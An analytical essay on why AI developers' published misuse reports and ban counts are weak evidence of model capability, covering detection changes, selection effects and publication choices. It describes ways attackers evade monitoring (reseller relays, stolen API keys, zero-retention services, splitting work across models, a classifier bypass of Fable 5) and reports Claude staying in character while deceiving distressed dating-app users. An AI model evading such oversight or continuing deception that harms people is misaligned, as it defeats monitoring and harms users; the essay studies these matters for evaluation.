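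### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the following six. Guru and colleagues write that this suggests "AI is helping attackers conduct increasingly sophisticated cyber operations with greater ease", but concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Chance does not plausibly explain the difference of 22.6 percentage points. If each half-year had 416 accounts, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. The sample changed, but it is unclear whether the population of malicious users changed too.

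It is possible to work out how much detection would have to change to produce the whole rise. Let $p$ be the true share of riskier accounts (medium or above) among all malicious accounts, $s_R$ the chance that a riskier account enters the sample, and $s_L$ the same chance for a low-risk account. The odds of finding a riskier account in the sample are then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s_R}{s_L}$$

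The observed odds rose by a factor of about 2.5, from $0.335/0.665 \approx 0.50$ in the first half-year to $0.561/0.439 \approx 1.28$ in the next. If the true mix $p/(1-p)$ stayed the same, $s_R/s_L$, the likelihood of riskier accounts entering the sample relative to low-risk ones, must have grown by the same factor.

A smaller change in detection would explain part of the rise. The table shows what share of the later sample would have been riskier if detection had not changed.

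| Growth in the relative chance of entering the sample | Riskier share with unchanged detection |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 1.5 times | 46% |
| 2 times | 39% |
| 2.5 times | 34% |

A factor of 2.5 is large for six months, but changes in which accounts entered the sample could produce it. Anthropic had to ban an account, and the account's records had to contain enough detail. If riskier accounts became 1.6 times as likely as before to pass each of these two filters, relative to low-risk ones, the combined effect would be $1.6 \times 1.6 \approx 2.6$. A shift towards coding agents during the year could have affected both filters, because coding agents leave fuller records.

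The published rise could also be smaller than the true one. Better automated detection might mostly catch clumsy beginners, which would lower the riskier share, or the most careful attackers may have become harder to catch.

Guru and colleagues' best evidence that behaviour changed is the shift in techniques. Between the two half-years, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9% and its use for automated data theft rose 6.2%. Its use for phishing fell 8.6%, and its use for building malware and other tools fell 12%. These changes fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are small compared with the jump in the risk score. Guru and colleagues also report that the most common techniques and their frequencies changed little, and that the median was 16 techniques in both periods.

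Movement inside a breached network was the strongest marker of a risky account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. But there were too few of them to explain the trend. Even if all 54 had appeared in the later half-year, they would have added only about 13 percentage points to the riskier share, assuming both half-years had the same number of accounts. Most of the remaining 10 points or so would have to come from something else.

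Part of a rise in risk scores could come from the scoring method. The score includes the model's capacity to enable the requested harm, so a user who made the same request to a newer and more capable Claude model could receive more points. The higher score would reflect a real increase in concern, but an analyst could not use it as independent evidence of the model's greater ability, because Anthropic would have already included that ability in the score.

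Reporting the share of scores above a cut-off can also make a modest shift look dramatic. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an increase of about 6 points in the average would raise the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Some real change in behaviour seems likely, because the techniques shifted in the same direction as the scores, but its size is unknown. Guru and colleagues also claim that the *number* of attackers using AI is growing. That claim has weaker support, because a sample chosen for its detail cannot show how many attackers there are.

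### The millions of other banned accounts

Anthropic bans far more accounts than it studies. On its Transparency Hub, a page of enforcement data, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, the only reporting period that falls wholly within the study's year. It reported 690,000 for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the following six (Anthropic, 2026).

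The study's year overlaps all three periods, so Anthropic banned between 1.45 million and 13.5 million accounts during it. The 832 accounts in the study are between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 16,000 of those. Most of the others probably had nothing to do with hacking. It would be fairer to compare the 832 with all accounts banned for cyber misuse, but Anthropic does not divide the totals on the hub by reason.

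The totals are a poor guide to how much misuse there is, as the whole series makes plain.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

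Malicious use is unlikely to have fallen by more than a third in early 2025 and then grown sixteenfold within a year. Anthropic doesn't explain the 2026 jump in bans, which could reflect more users, automated sign-ups, stricter enforcement or a new kind of abuse. The higher rate of overturned bans suggests that more of the bans were mistaken, although Anthropic may also have become more willing to reverse them.

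The stated grounds for a ban changed as well. In February and August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy. Since January 2026, it has also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions. The total could therefore include someone who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it but never tried to harm anyone.

This also affects how to read the risk trend, because the study's last three months fall in the half-year when total bans rose almost eightfold. Whatever caused that rise, the population of banned accounts can change a great deal in six months, so a 2.5-fold change in the relative chance of entering the sample is more plausible.

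### OpenAI's count of networks

OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. In October 2025, it wrote that it had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" since February 2024, which is about two a month. Because the count covers only reported networks, it leaves out any that OpenAI banned without describing them publicly.

A network can be almost any size. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to distil its model. That is 18 times as many accounts as in Anthropic's whole study. If OpenAI counted accounts, this one campaign would swamp dozens of smaller operations, but as a network it counts once. (The article refers to the 15,000 both as "users" and as "user accounts", which could be very different numbers.)

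Anthropic's study may instead overcount attackers. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but one attacker can hold several accounts, as the Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report did. Unless Anthropic merged such accounts, the 832 accounts belong to fewer than 832 attackers, and one group with many accounts could affect the percentages.

The numbers in OpenAI's successive reports also can't be compared over time. The June 2025 edition described ten cases across social engineering, influence operations and cyber threats. A year later, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two clusters of accounts, both apparently Chinese influence operations. The drop from ten to two reflects a change in what OpenAI chose to write about. In October 2026, OpenAI published a report on one Russian and one Iranian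 operation without disclosing how many accounts were involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that OpenAI has studied 30 influence operations since early 2024. Subtracting these from the 40 networks would not give a reliable count of scams and hacking, because the two figures are a year apart and nothing indicates that an "operation" and a "network" are the same unit.

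### What would make the counts comparable

Developers could fix the problem of units fairly easily by publishing a rule for when several accounts belong to one operation, and counting both accounts and operations. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* goes further and separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. That distinction matters for uplift because AI might bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often, and a count of banned accounts doesn't separate the two effects.

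The counts also need stable categories, because a total that combines hackers, fraudsters and people in unsupported countries can rise while hacking falls. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) shows that fixed reporting formats are practical. It includes quantitative and qualitative templates that European law requires for part of Anthropic's service. These templates deal with moderation and enforcement, so they wouldn't settle a question about capability.

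Ban totals can also rise because ordinary use grows. Anthropic's bans roughly doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second, but if its number of users also doubled, the rate of bans per user stayed about the same. Bans per million active users, or per million hours of agent use, would be more informative than a total.

Even a ratio can mislead when one side is harder to detect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. Scammers, unlike people checking a suspicious message, have reason to hide what they are doing. If OpenAI recognised only a third of the scammers' use and had not corrected for this, the true ratio would be about one to one.

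The hardest problem is that detection changes over time, and Anthropic's study will make this worse in one respect. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has used the findings to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk actors. This is a good use of the findings, but a future sample will probably contain more high-risk accounts because of the update alone.

Anthropic could keep its old detection system and run it on new activity alongside the current one. If the riskier share rose under both systems, better detection would be much less likely to explain the rise. The old system would gradually miss more attackers as they learned to avoid it, so Anthropic would also want to run the current system on any records it still has from the earlier period.

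Reviewing a random sample of all accounts would avoid dependence on any detector, but malicious accounts are probably too rare for this to be practical. If one account in 10,000 were malicious, investigators would have to review 100,000 accounts to find about ten. It might work better to review a large share of the accounts that look suspicious and a small random share of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the different sampling rates.

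To be evidence about a capability threshold, the count would have to measure something in the threshold's definition. Anthropic could report, for each model, how many accounts got Claude to build a working exploit against a well-defended system, and in how many of those cases its investigators confirmed that the exploit worked. Such a count would confirm that the model has the ability and give an estimate of how many ordinary attackers can use it.

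## Which malicious users developers catch

Even a count of confirmed exploits for each model would cover only the users a developer had caught. These users are probably less careful than the rest, and safeguards may have kept them away from the strongest models. Such systematic differences between the cases a developer sees and all the cases that exist cause distortions called selection effects. Most of these effects make a model look less capable than it is, but some make it look more capable.

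### Careless users

Some users make detection easy. OpenAI found that some workers in the romance scam aimed at Indonesian men had identified themselves, for example by asking ChatGPT for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer". An amateur hacker in Ethiopia used Claude and OpenAI agents to access data from at least 14 companies. According to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, he also asked the same Claude agent to edit his résumé, which contained his full name and location. His prompts became known after the owner of a server he had taken over contacted the research group OALABS.

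Skilled users can go unnoticed for longer. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a set of malicious tools for Linux computers that its analysts first took for months of work by a coordinated team. Planning files that the developer accidentally exposed then revealed that one person had produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool. Nothing in the malware itself had shown this. Check Point Research concludes that capable attackers leave far fewer traces in criminal forums. They probably also leave far fewer in AI developers' logs, where someone who writes orderly software specifications looks like any other programmer.

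Google and Microsoft also started their early searches from attackers they already knew. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* still names established state-linked groups, such as APT42 and APT24, among Gemini's users.

A sample made up mostly of careless users misses what a disciplined expert can get from a model, so it understates the model's maximum ability. But it may exaggerate typical uplift, because beginners have little skill of their own and almost anything they achieve seems to come from the model.

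### Work split into harmless pieces

Some operations look harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic found more than 4,700 Claude personas posing as real people on a network of dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged. Other companies' models suggested replies for the operation's human workers, checked photographs and made profile pictures.

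An operator can also spread an attack across many models. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reports that one operator connected more than 10 AI models to tools for scouting, scanning and exploiting targets. If the operator divided the work evenly, each developer would see at most a tenth of it and could accurately report that its model gave minor help.

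Splitting work across models therefore usually makes each one look less capable than it is. But a developer overestimates its own model if it credits that model with a whole operation in which a competitor's model did the hardest part. Several models that each fall short of a threshold might also be able to do what it describes when used together.

### Relays, stolen keys and services that keep no data

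A reseller relay passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts that hide who the customers are. The relay used for the poxvirus grant application served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic could still identify the hour in which one customer produced the application. But a relay usually hides a customer's background, which matters because the lower biological thresholds depend on whether the user is a novice.

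Relays can also mislead customers about which model they are using. According to Anthropic, one group sold cheap access to "Claude" but sent the requests to a different model. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days, mostly to Opus models, while the customers thought they were using Kimi. A criminal's belief that a particular model wrote their malware is therefore weak evidence about that model.

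Stolen API keys make an attacker's requests look like a legitimate customer's. An API key is a code that lets software call a model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist who attacked European political organisations worked for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own.

Thieves who use stolen AI access heavily are easier to notice. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a supplier to a resale service who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours with one victim's keys, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. Another group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A spy who needed only a few hundred answers could avoid notice in the same way, so cases discovered through unusual bills will tend to exclude the most careful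 users.

Developers also offer some business customers zero data retention, under which they do not keep the customers' prompts or the model's answers. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its content. However, its programmers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, and discussed their customers there. Anthropic therefore learned more about how the platform worked than about the science on it. After the bans, scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

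Anthropic has narrowed this gap for its strongest models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the company now keeps all prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for customers with a no-retention agreement. The gap remains for Anthropic's weaker models, to which its safeguards send many of the users it most needs to monitor.

### Safeguards that push users towards weaker models

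The bird flu researcher, whom Anthropic's classifiers kept on its weakest models, is one example of this displacement. Fable 5 displaces users automatically. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) explains that Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. When its classifiers block a risky request about biology or computer security, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers in most cases. A hacker who asks Fable 5 for help may therefore get it from Opus 4.8, and the record will show only what Opus 4.8 could do.

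Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest model would save an attacker 100 hours and a weaker one 20. If safeguards divert nine attackers out of ten to the weaker model, the average saving in the developer's records is

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 100 = 28 \text{ hours}$$

Even a request that gets past the safeguards may reveal little about the model's ability. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a minor bypass tends to release only mild material. If a criminal had found this bypass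 first, Anthropic would have had a case of misuse but no evidence that Fable could do more than weaker models.

Blocking does give analysts a record of what someone attempted. The chikungunya investigation began with a blocked request. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* gives Anthropic's estimate that Fable's classifiers would trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Even a 1% rate would flag 10,000 sessions in every million, though most would be harmless because the classifiers are set broadly.

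These records are most complete on subjects the developer already worries about. The classifier let most of the two toxin researchers' work through, and Anthropic banned their accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. Someone doing the same work in a supported country might not have been flagged.

### Users who run open-weight models

A user can also switch from hosted models to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately without the developer being able to monitor it. A security specialist quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that an attacker could run GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, without safety guardrails and with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Misuse reports will miss nearly all of this use, so it matters how many malicious users have switched.

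Early in 2026, more malicious users seem to have wanted to switch to private models than managed to. Check Point Research found forum users of all skill levels looking for private models to avoid bans and moderation. They quoted costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and training times of 3 to 12 months, and complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". Transmit Security cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model.

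Check Point Research also cites a comparison by the makers of RAPTOR, a tool for security research. Commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, for about three cents per flaw, while local models often wrote broken code. But one of the commercial models was GPT-4, which was already old, so the comparison may not apply to the open-weight models of mid-2026.

Later sources suggest that private models have become more useful. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, covering the first half of 2026, describes criminals' access to open-source AI as "commoditized". Lawfare takes a middle position, arguing that attackers cannot simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but that experts use such models to work faster and find flaws.

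Forum posts are a biased sample too, because someone whose private model works well has little reason to ask strangers for advice. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which describes itself as the first systematic study of uncensored models, avoids this problem by searching for the models instead of their users, identifying unknown models through their relationships to known ones. Even a complete list of models would not reveal what people do with them in private.

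Misuse cases become less reliable evidence about whether a hosted model such as Claude has crossed a threshold if experts move to private models first. The developer's remaining cases will increasingly involve less skilled users and understate what the hosted model could do for an expert. This had probably not happened on a large scale by February 2026, but Lawfare's account suggests that experts have the most to gain from moving.

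Some users who think they are using a private model are unknowingly sending their requests to a commercial service. Google found that some "private" criminal models were wrappers around commercial services, according to Transmit Security. Similarly, a Moonshot customer who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded surveillance data about one person to what the customer thought was Kimi, but Moonshot forwarded the data to Anthropic.

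### Attempts that nobody else sees

Developers also see attacks that fail and tools that nobody has used yet. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates and targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic gives details of three attacks in which the group took data or gained access to internal systems. If those were the only successes, the success rate was about 6%. An investigator who learned of attacks only from breached organisations would see three successes and no failures, and might greatly overestimate what the group and its model could do.

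Seeing an attacker's work early can also raise a capability estimate. GTG-10007 had Claude search the software of security products and network equipment for flaws, write code to exploit them and test it on copies in a laboratory. One automated workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one security product, though only in its own lab. Victims could not have reported exploits that the group had not yet used. These records are directly relevant to the part of OpenAI's High cyber level that concerns finding and exploiting flaws automatically.

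Failed attempts can also show which model an attacker wanted. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen approaches all failed.

### Why there were no Fable or Mythos cases

Anthropic's September report describes only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, a distillation campaign. A lack of capability cannot be the reason, because Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Four other explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

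The first is that the safeguards worked. The distillation campaign is the best evidence for this. Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. However, a classifier can ruin distillation by blocking most requests, because distillation needs many good answers, while a hacker might need only one.

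Restricted access is another explanation. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. It released Fable on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Fable was available for about 65 of the 274 days from December to August, or 24%.

This short period could explain much of the absence. Suppose Anthropic published 20 misuse cases spread evenly over the nine months, and a share $s$ of serious misuse moved to Fable whenever it was available. The chance that none of the 20 cases involved Fable would then be $(1 - 0.24s)^{20}$.

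| Share of misuse on Fable while it was available | Chance of no Fable case among 20 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 62% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 8% |

Unless attackers moved to Fable in large numbers, the absence of cases would be unsurprising even if Fable had no special safeguards. Investigations also take time, so a case from July or August is less likely to appear in a September report.

The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* reports that a small group gained unauthorised access to the earlier Mythos Preview in April, on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group asked the model only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Nobody has reported that the group used the model for an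 attack.

That caution makes a third explanation, that Anthropic missed some misuse, harder to dismiss. Anthropic has missed incidents in its own records before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents, but Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. These were test records, where nobody was trying to hide from Anthropic, so malicious customers are probably harder to find.

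Finally, attackers may not have moved to Fable yet. GTG-10007 was finding possible zero-days without it, and an attacker with a working routine has little reason to change models. But at least some users adopt new models quickly. The newest Opus model that Anthropic mentioned at the end of June was Opus 4.8, and the poxvirus relay was using Opus 5 by the end of August. Zhipu and GTG-50020 also looked for stronger models.

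Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by following the accounts it has already banned for misuse of its other models.

| Explanation | What the records should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| The safeguards worked | Many attempts by those accounts on Fable, followed by blocks and a move to other models |
| Access was restricted | Attempts on Fable that start and stop with its availability, and no outsiders in the Mythos partners' logs |
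| Detection missed it | Misuse that a second, more thorough search finds in saved Fable and Mythos traffic |
| Attackers had not moved | Few attempts by those accounts on Fable, even while it was available to them |

The number of attempts to misuse Fable would be the most useful figure, provided that Anthropic counts requests sent to Fable even when Opus 4.8 answers them. Otherwise, when the safeguards redirect a request to Opus, Anthropic could record it as an Opus case, making it look as though the attacker had never tried Fable. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the September report has no broader figures on how much misuse Anthropic detects.

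The public evidence best supports two explanations, Fable's short availability and its safeguards, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each contributed. Anthropic deletes almost all of the saved Mythos-class traffic after 30 days, so a second search would have to be done quickly.

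## Which cases developers publish

Developers don't publish everything they catch. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical. Cases chosen that way can show that something has happened at least once, but not how often it happens or whether it is becoming more common.

Some of Anthropic's claims don't clearly distinguish whether a method is used from how common it is. Anthropic writes that the method it documented in November 2025, in which an AI model carries out most of an attack, "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The published cases are enough to support this claim if it means that at least one state group, one criminal and one hacktivist now work this way. They aren't enough to show that the method is common among all three, because an attacker who used Claude only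 to fix a script was less likely to appear in the report.

### What a chosen sample can support

Choosing cases for their novelty makes misuse seem to be always advancing. Once a developer has described a technique, it is no longer novel, so the developer has to find a different one for its next report. Investigating more operations has a similar effect. Suppose that one malicious operation in 1,000 is remarkable enough to publish. A developer that investigates 1,000 operations a year has a 63% chance of finding at least one remarkable case. If it investigates 10,000, it should expect to find about ten. Its reports would become more alarming even if neither the models nor the typical attacker had changed.

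Anthropic does not apply the novelty test strictly. It says that the network of fake dating apps used no novel misuse techniques, and stresses the network's scale instead. The reporting period is also not clearly defined. Anthropic gives it as "the past eight months" in the introduction and "the past six months" in the section on cyber operations, although the cases in that section run from December 2025 to August 2026. Measuring a trend would require a fixed period and a fixed rule for including cases.

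Choosing the most dramatic cases also weakens the safer claim that something happened at least once. Suppose a developer investigates 200 operations, none of which qualifies under a threshold, and has a 1% chance of misjudging each one as qualifying. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$, and the false alarm would be a strong candidate for publication. Developers presumably check their most striking cases more carefully, which lowers the risk. But the risk still grows with the number of cases they choose from, and they rarely publish that number.

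### Reasons to publish a case

Anthropic says it publishes because it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it shares its findings to enable stronger defences across the internet. These are good reasons, but both companies also benefit from publishing in other ways.

The reports make developers look vigilant, because the published cases usually end with a ban. Anthropic's September report is some evidence that developers don't leave out cases that embarrass them, though worse ones could still be missing. Anthropic admits that the operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of a ban, and that Claude stayed in character in effectively all the dating-app exchanges it sampled. In a few of those exchanges, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning had identified the harm.

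OpenAI openly connects its reports to policy. Its June 2025 summary cites the company's submission to the US government's AI Action Plan and presents disrupting misuse as part of building "democratic AI". Anthropic uses its biological cases to argue that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-access programmes, which check who the users are. It chose those cases partly to illustrate how hard dual-use research is to judge, so it is unsurprising that they support this argument. Neither example shows that a company included or dropped a case to suit its policy position.

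Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of its findings, because the seven Chinese labs it accuses of illicit distillation are its competitors. It names all seven, but not the American lab whose model one of them also targeted. It may have left that lab unnamed simply because the lab was a victim.

Product promotion is easiest to document at Google. Google's post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the company's November threat findings together with a product, Google AI Threat Defense. The full report from Google Threat Intelligence Group has an invitation to book a product demonstration above the text, as the February and May reports did. A company that sells defences has a reason to prefer frightening cases, but it is conjecture that Google chose its cases for this reason. Google also stated in 2025 and 2026 that attackers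 had gained no breakthrough capabilities, which would not have helped it sell defences.

### Reasons to hold a case back

Developers tell readers about some of the details they withhold. Anthropic left names, biological agents and techniques out of the biology cases it published. It published some of the dating-app network's domains and internet addresses, but gave details of how the apps evaded app-store review directly to Apple and Google. It published only a small sample of the techniques labs used to extract Claude's reasoning.

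All of these omissions are from cases that Anthropic published. Developers probably also withhold whole cases to protect an investigation or avoid teaching a dangerous method, though this is conjecture. Police who are watching a suspect, for example, would not want the suspect to read about it.

Withholding hazardous detail makes cases hardest to judge in biology. Readers can judge a good deal about a hacking case without seeing the exploit code, but much less about a biological case without knowing the agent, the technique or the model's answers. A developer would also have to remove more detail the closer a case came to a threshold. The lack of a convincing public case is therefore weaker evidence about biological thresholds than about cyber ones.

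Developers might withhold a case to avoid alarming customers or regulators. This motive is the hardest to document, because a suppressed case leaves no public trace. Anthropic says more than once that attackers stole AI keys from its customers' systems and never compromised its own. This suggests some concern about customers' reactions, but it is not evidence of suppression. Hiding a serious case would also be risky, because a victim or the police might disclose it later.

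### The precedent in commercial threat reports

The closest studied precedent is public reporting by cybersecurity companies. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay analysed 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018. Commercial firms published 629 of them, and independent research centres published the other 71.

The study treats commercial reports mainly as marketing. It predicts that firms will favour operations with an unusual technique, a high-profile victim and a high-profile attacker, and therefore neglect attacks on activists, journalists and charities, which can't afford expensive protection. The three criteria came from public statements, existing research and one formal interview with a researcher at a security firm.

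Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 focused mainly on one. When the commercial reports attributed such threats to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases (88%). The independent reports named one of those three in 6 of 17 cases and attributed the rest to countries such as Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

The 13% figure does not by itself prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks were on civil society. The reporting on APT28, the Russian state group, is better evidence. Civil society made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, according to a security firm, and 21% in another, according to Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

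A preference for unusual techniques can leave less sophisticated operations unreported. Citizen Lab described a phishing operation against Tibetan activists that it estimated had cost about $1,000. No commercial firm had reported on it. Six months later, when the same attackers had become more sophisticated, a firm reported on one of their campaigns.

Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Their data can't prove why firms chose their cases, and the independent centres are themselves biased towards civil society. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, and all three of the study's detailed examples were based on its reports. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that public reporting was still a rich source of information but omitted a "significant chunk" of threatening activity.

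The finding about civil society probably doesn't apply well to AI developers, because the attacker is the developer's user and the developer can see an attack whether or not the victim can pay for protection. Surveillance is one of the seven harm areas in Anthropic's report, and OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a smear campaign against Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist.

The selection criteria apply better to AI developers, especially Google, which sells security services. Anthropic itself says it prefers novel cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a single operation, which promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The operation seems to have reached relatively small audiences, but OpenAI thought its "elaborate construction" set it apart from other Russian operations.

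If developers favour unusual cases, they will tend to leave out unskilled users who get help with well-known methods, which are the users the lower biological thresholds concern. Any developer would see that the case of a novice who had nearly finished a known weapon was important, but might find the case of a novice who had made modest progress too ordinary to publish.

### Countries and companies

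Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report were likely Chinese in origin. Even if the ten had been a random sample of the misuse that OpenAI caught, the sample would be so small that the true Chinese share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

Other reports also concentrate on a few countries. Three of Anthropic's six conventional weapons cases and all seven labs in its distillation section are Chinese. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes Google's February 2026 findings as covering state-backed attackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

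China, Russia and Iran may appear often in published cases because they account for much of the serious misuse. But Anthropic also bars users in those countries, so even ordinary use from there can lead to an investigation, and American companies may expect their readers to care most about America's adversaries. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations using only the published cases. They would need a developer to report the country behind every operation it investigated, including those it didn't describe.

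Some published cases don't fit the pattern. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a marketing company in the Philippines, an American ally, that used ChatGPT to praise the country's president. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers a criminal operation in Cambodia that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026. Google's February 2026 report also included Saudi influence operators, according to @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026).

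The skew toward these countries matters for capability thresholds mainly because many of the published cases from them involve state-backed groups, whose members are usually skilled. Those cases are poor evidence of how much a model helps novices.

The skew by company is harder to measure. In June 2025, OpenAI welcomed threat reports from "our peers at Google and Anthropic" and named no other developer. This was not a full count of the developers that publish such reports, but METR has counted twelve with published safety policies, and a company can promise safeguards at a capability threshold without promising to publish misuse cases. If a developer never publishes cases, their absence is certain whether or not its model is dangerous, so it has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and is not evidence either way.

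A company can also report misuse of another company's product. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek, but DeepSeek forwarded their requests to Claude. Anthropic then reported the case, which it could not have done if DeepSeek had answered the requests with its own model. A developer that publishes many cases may therefore just be more open than its rivals, so the number of cases is no basis for ranking models by danger.

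### The delay before publication

Misuse reports are a lagging indicator, meaning they change only after the activity they track does. The table gives approximate delays for some published cases. The discovery dates for the two Google cases come from @IT, and the dates for the Iranian operation come from CNA.

| Case | Starting point | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HONESTCUE, malware that requests code from Gemini | Google found it in September 2025 | February 2026 | 5 months |
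| COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange | Google found it in November 2025 | February 2026 | 3 months |
| Earliest operations in Anthropic's latest report | Anthropic disrupted them in December 2025 | September 2026 | 9 months |
| Fake dating apps | Anthropic observed them in April 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |
| Two toxin projects | Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months |
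| Iranian operation with fake journalists | First articles appeared in July 2025 | October 2026 | 15 months |

The Iranian operation has the longest delay because its delay is measured from the first known activity. The operation was still placing articles in October 2026, so OpenAI published soon after the latest of them. The delays for the other cases are measured from a point when the developer already knew about the activity, or had at least observed it.

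Part of the delay comes from publishing in batches. Google's four reports of 2026 came out on 12 February, 11 May, 8 September and 16 November. If Google finished investigating a case just after one report, it would normally publish the case two to four months later, in the next. OpenAI can avoid this delay by publishing posts about single cases.

Waiting to publish can also improve the evidence. Anthropic finished its first investigation of the chikungunya platform in May 2026. Later activity showed that the operator was testing new versions of the platform to make sure sensitive biology questions never reached Claude, and suggested that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

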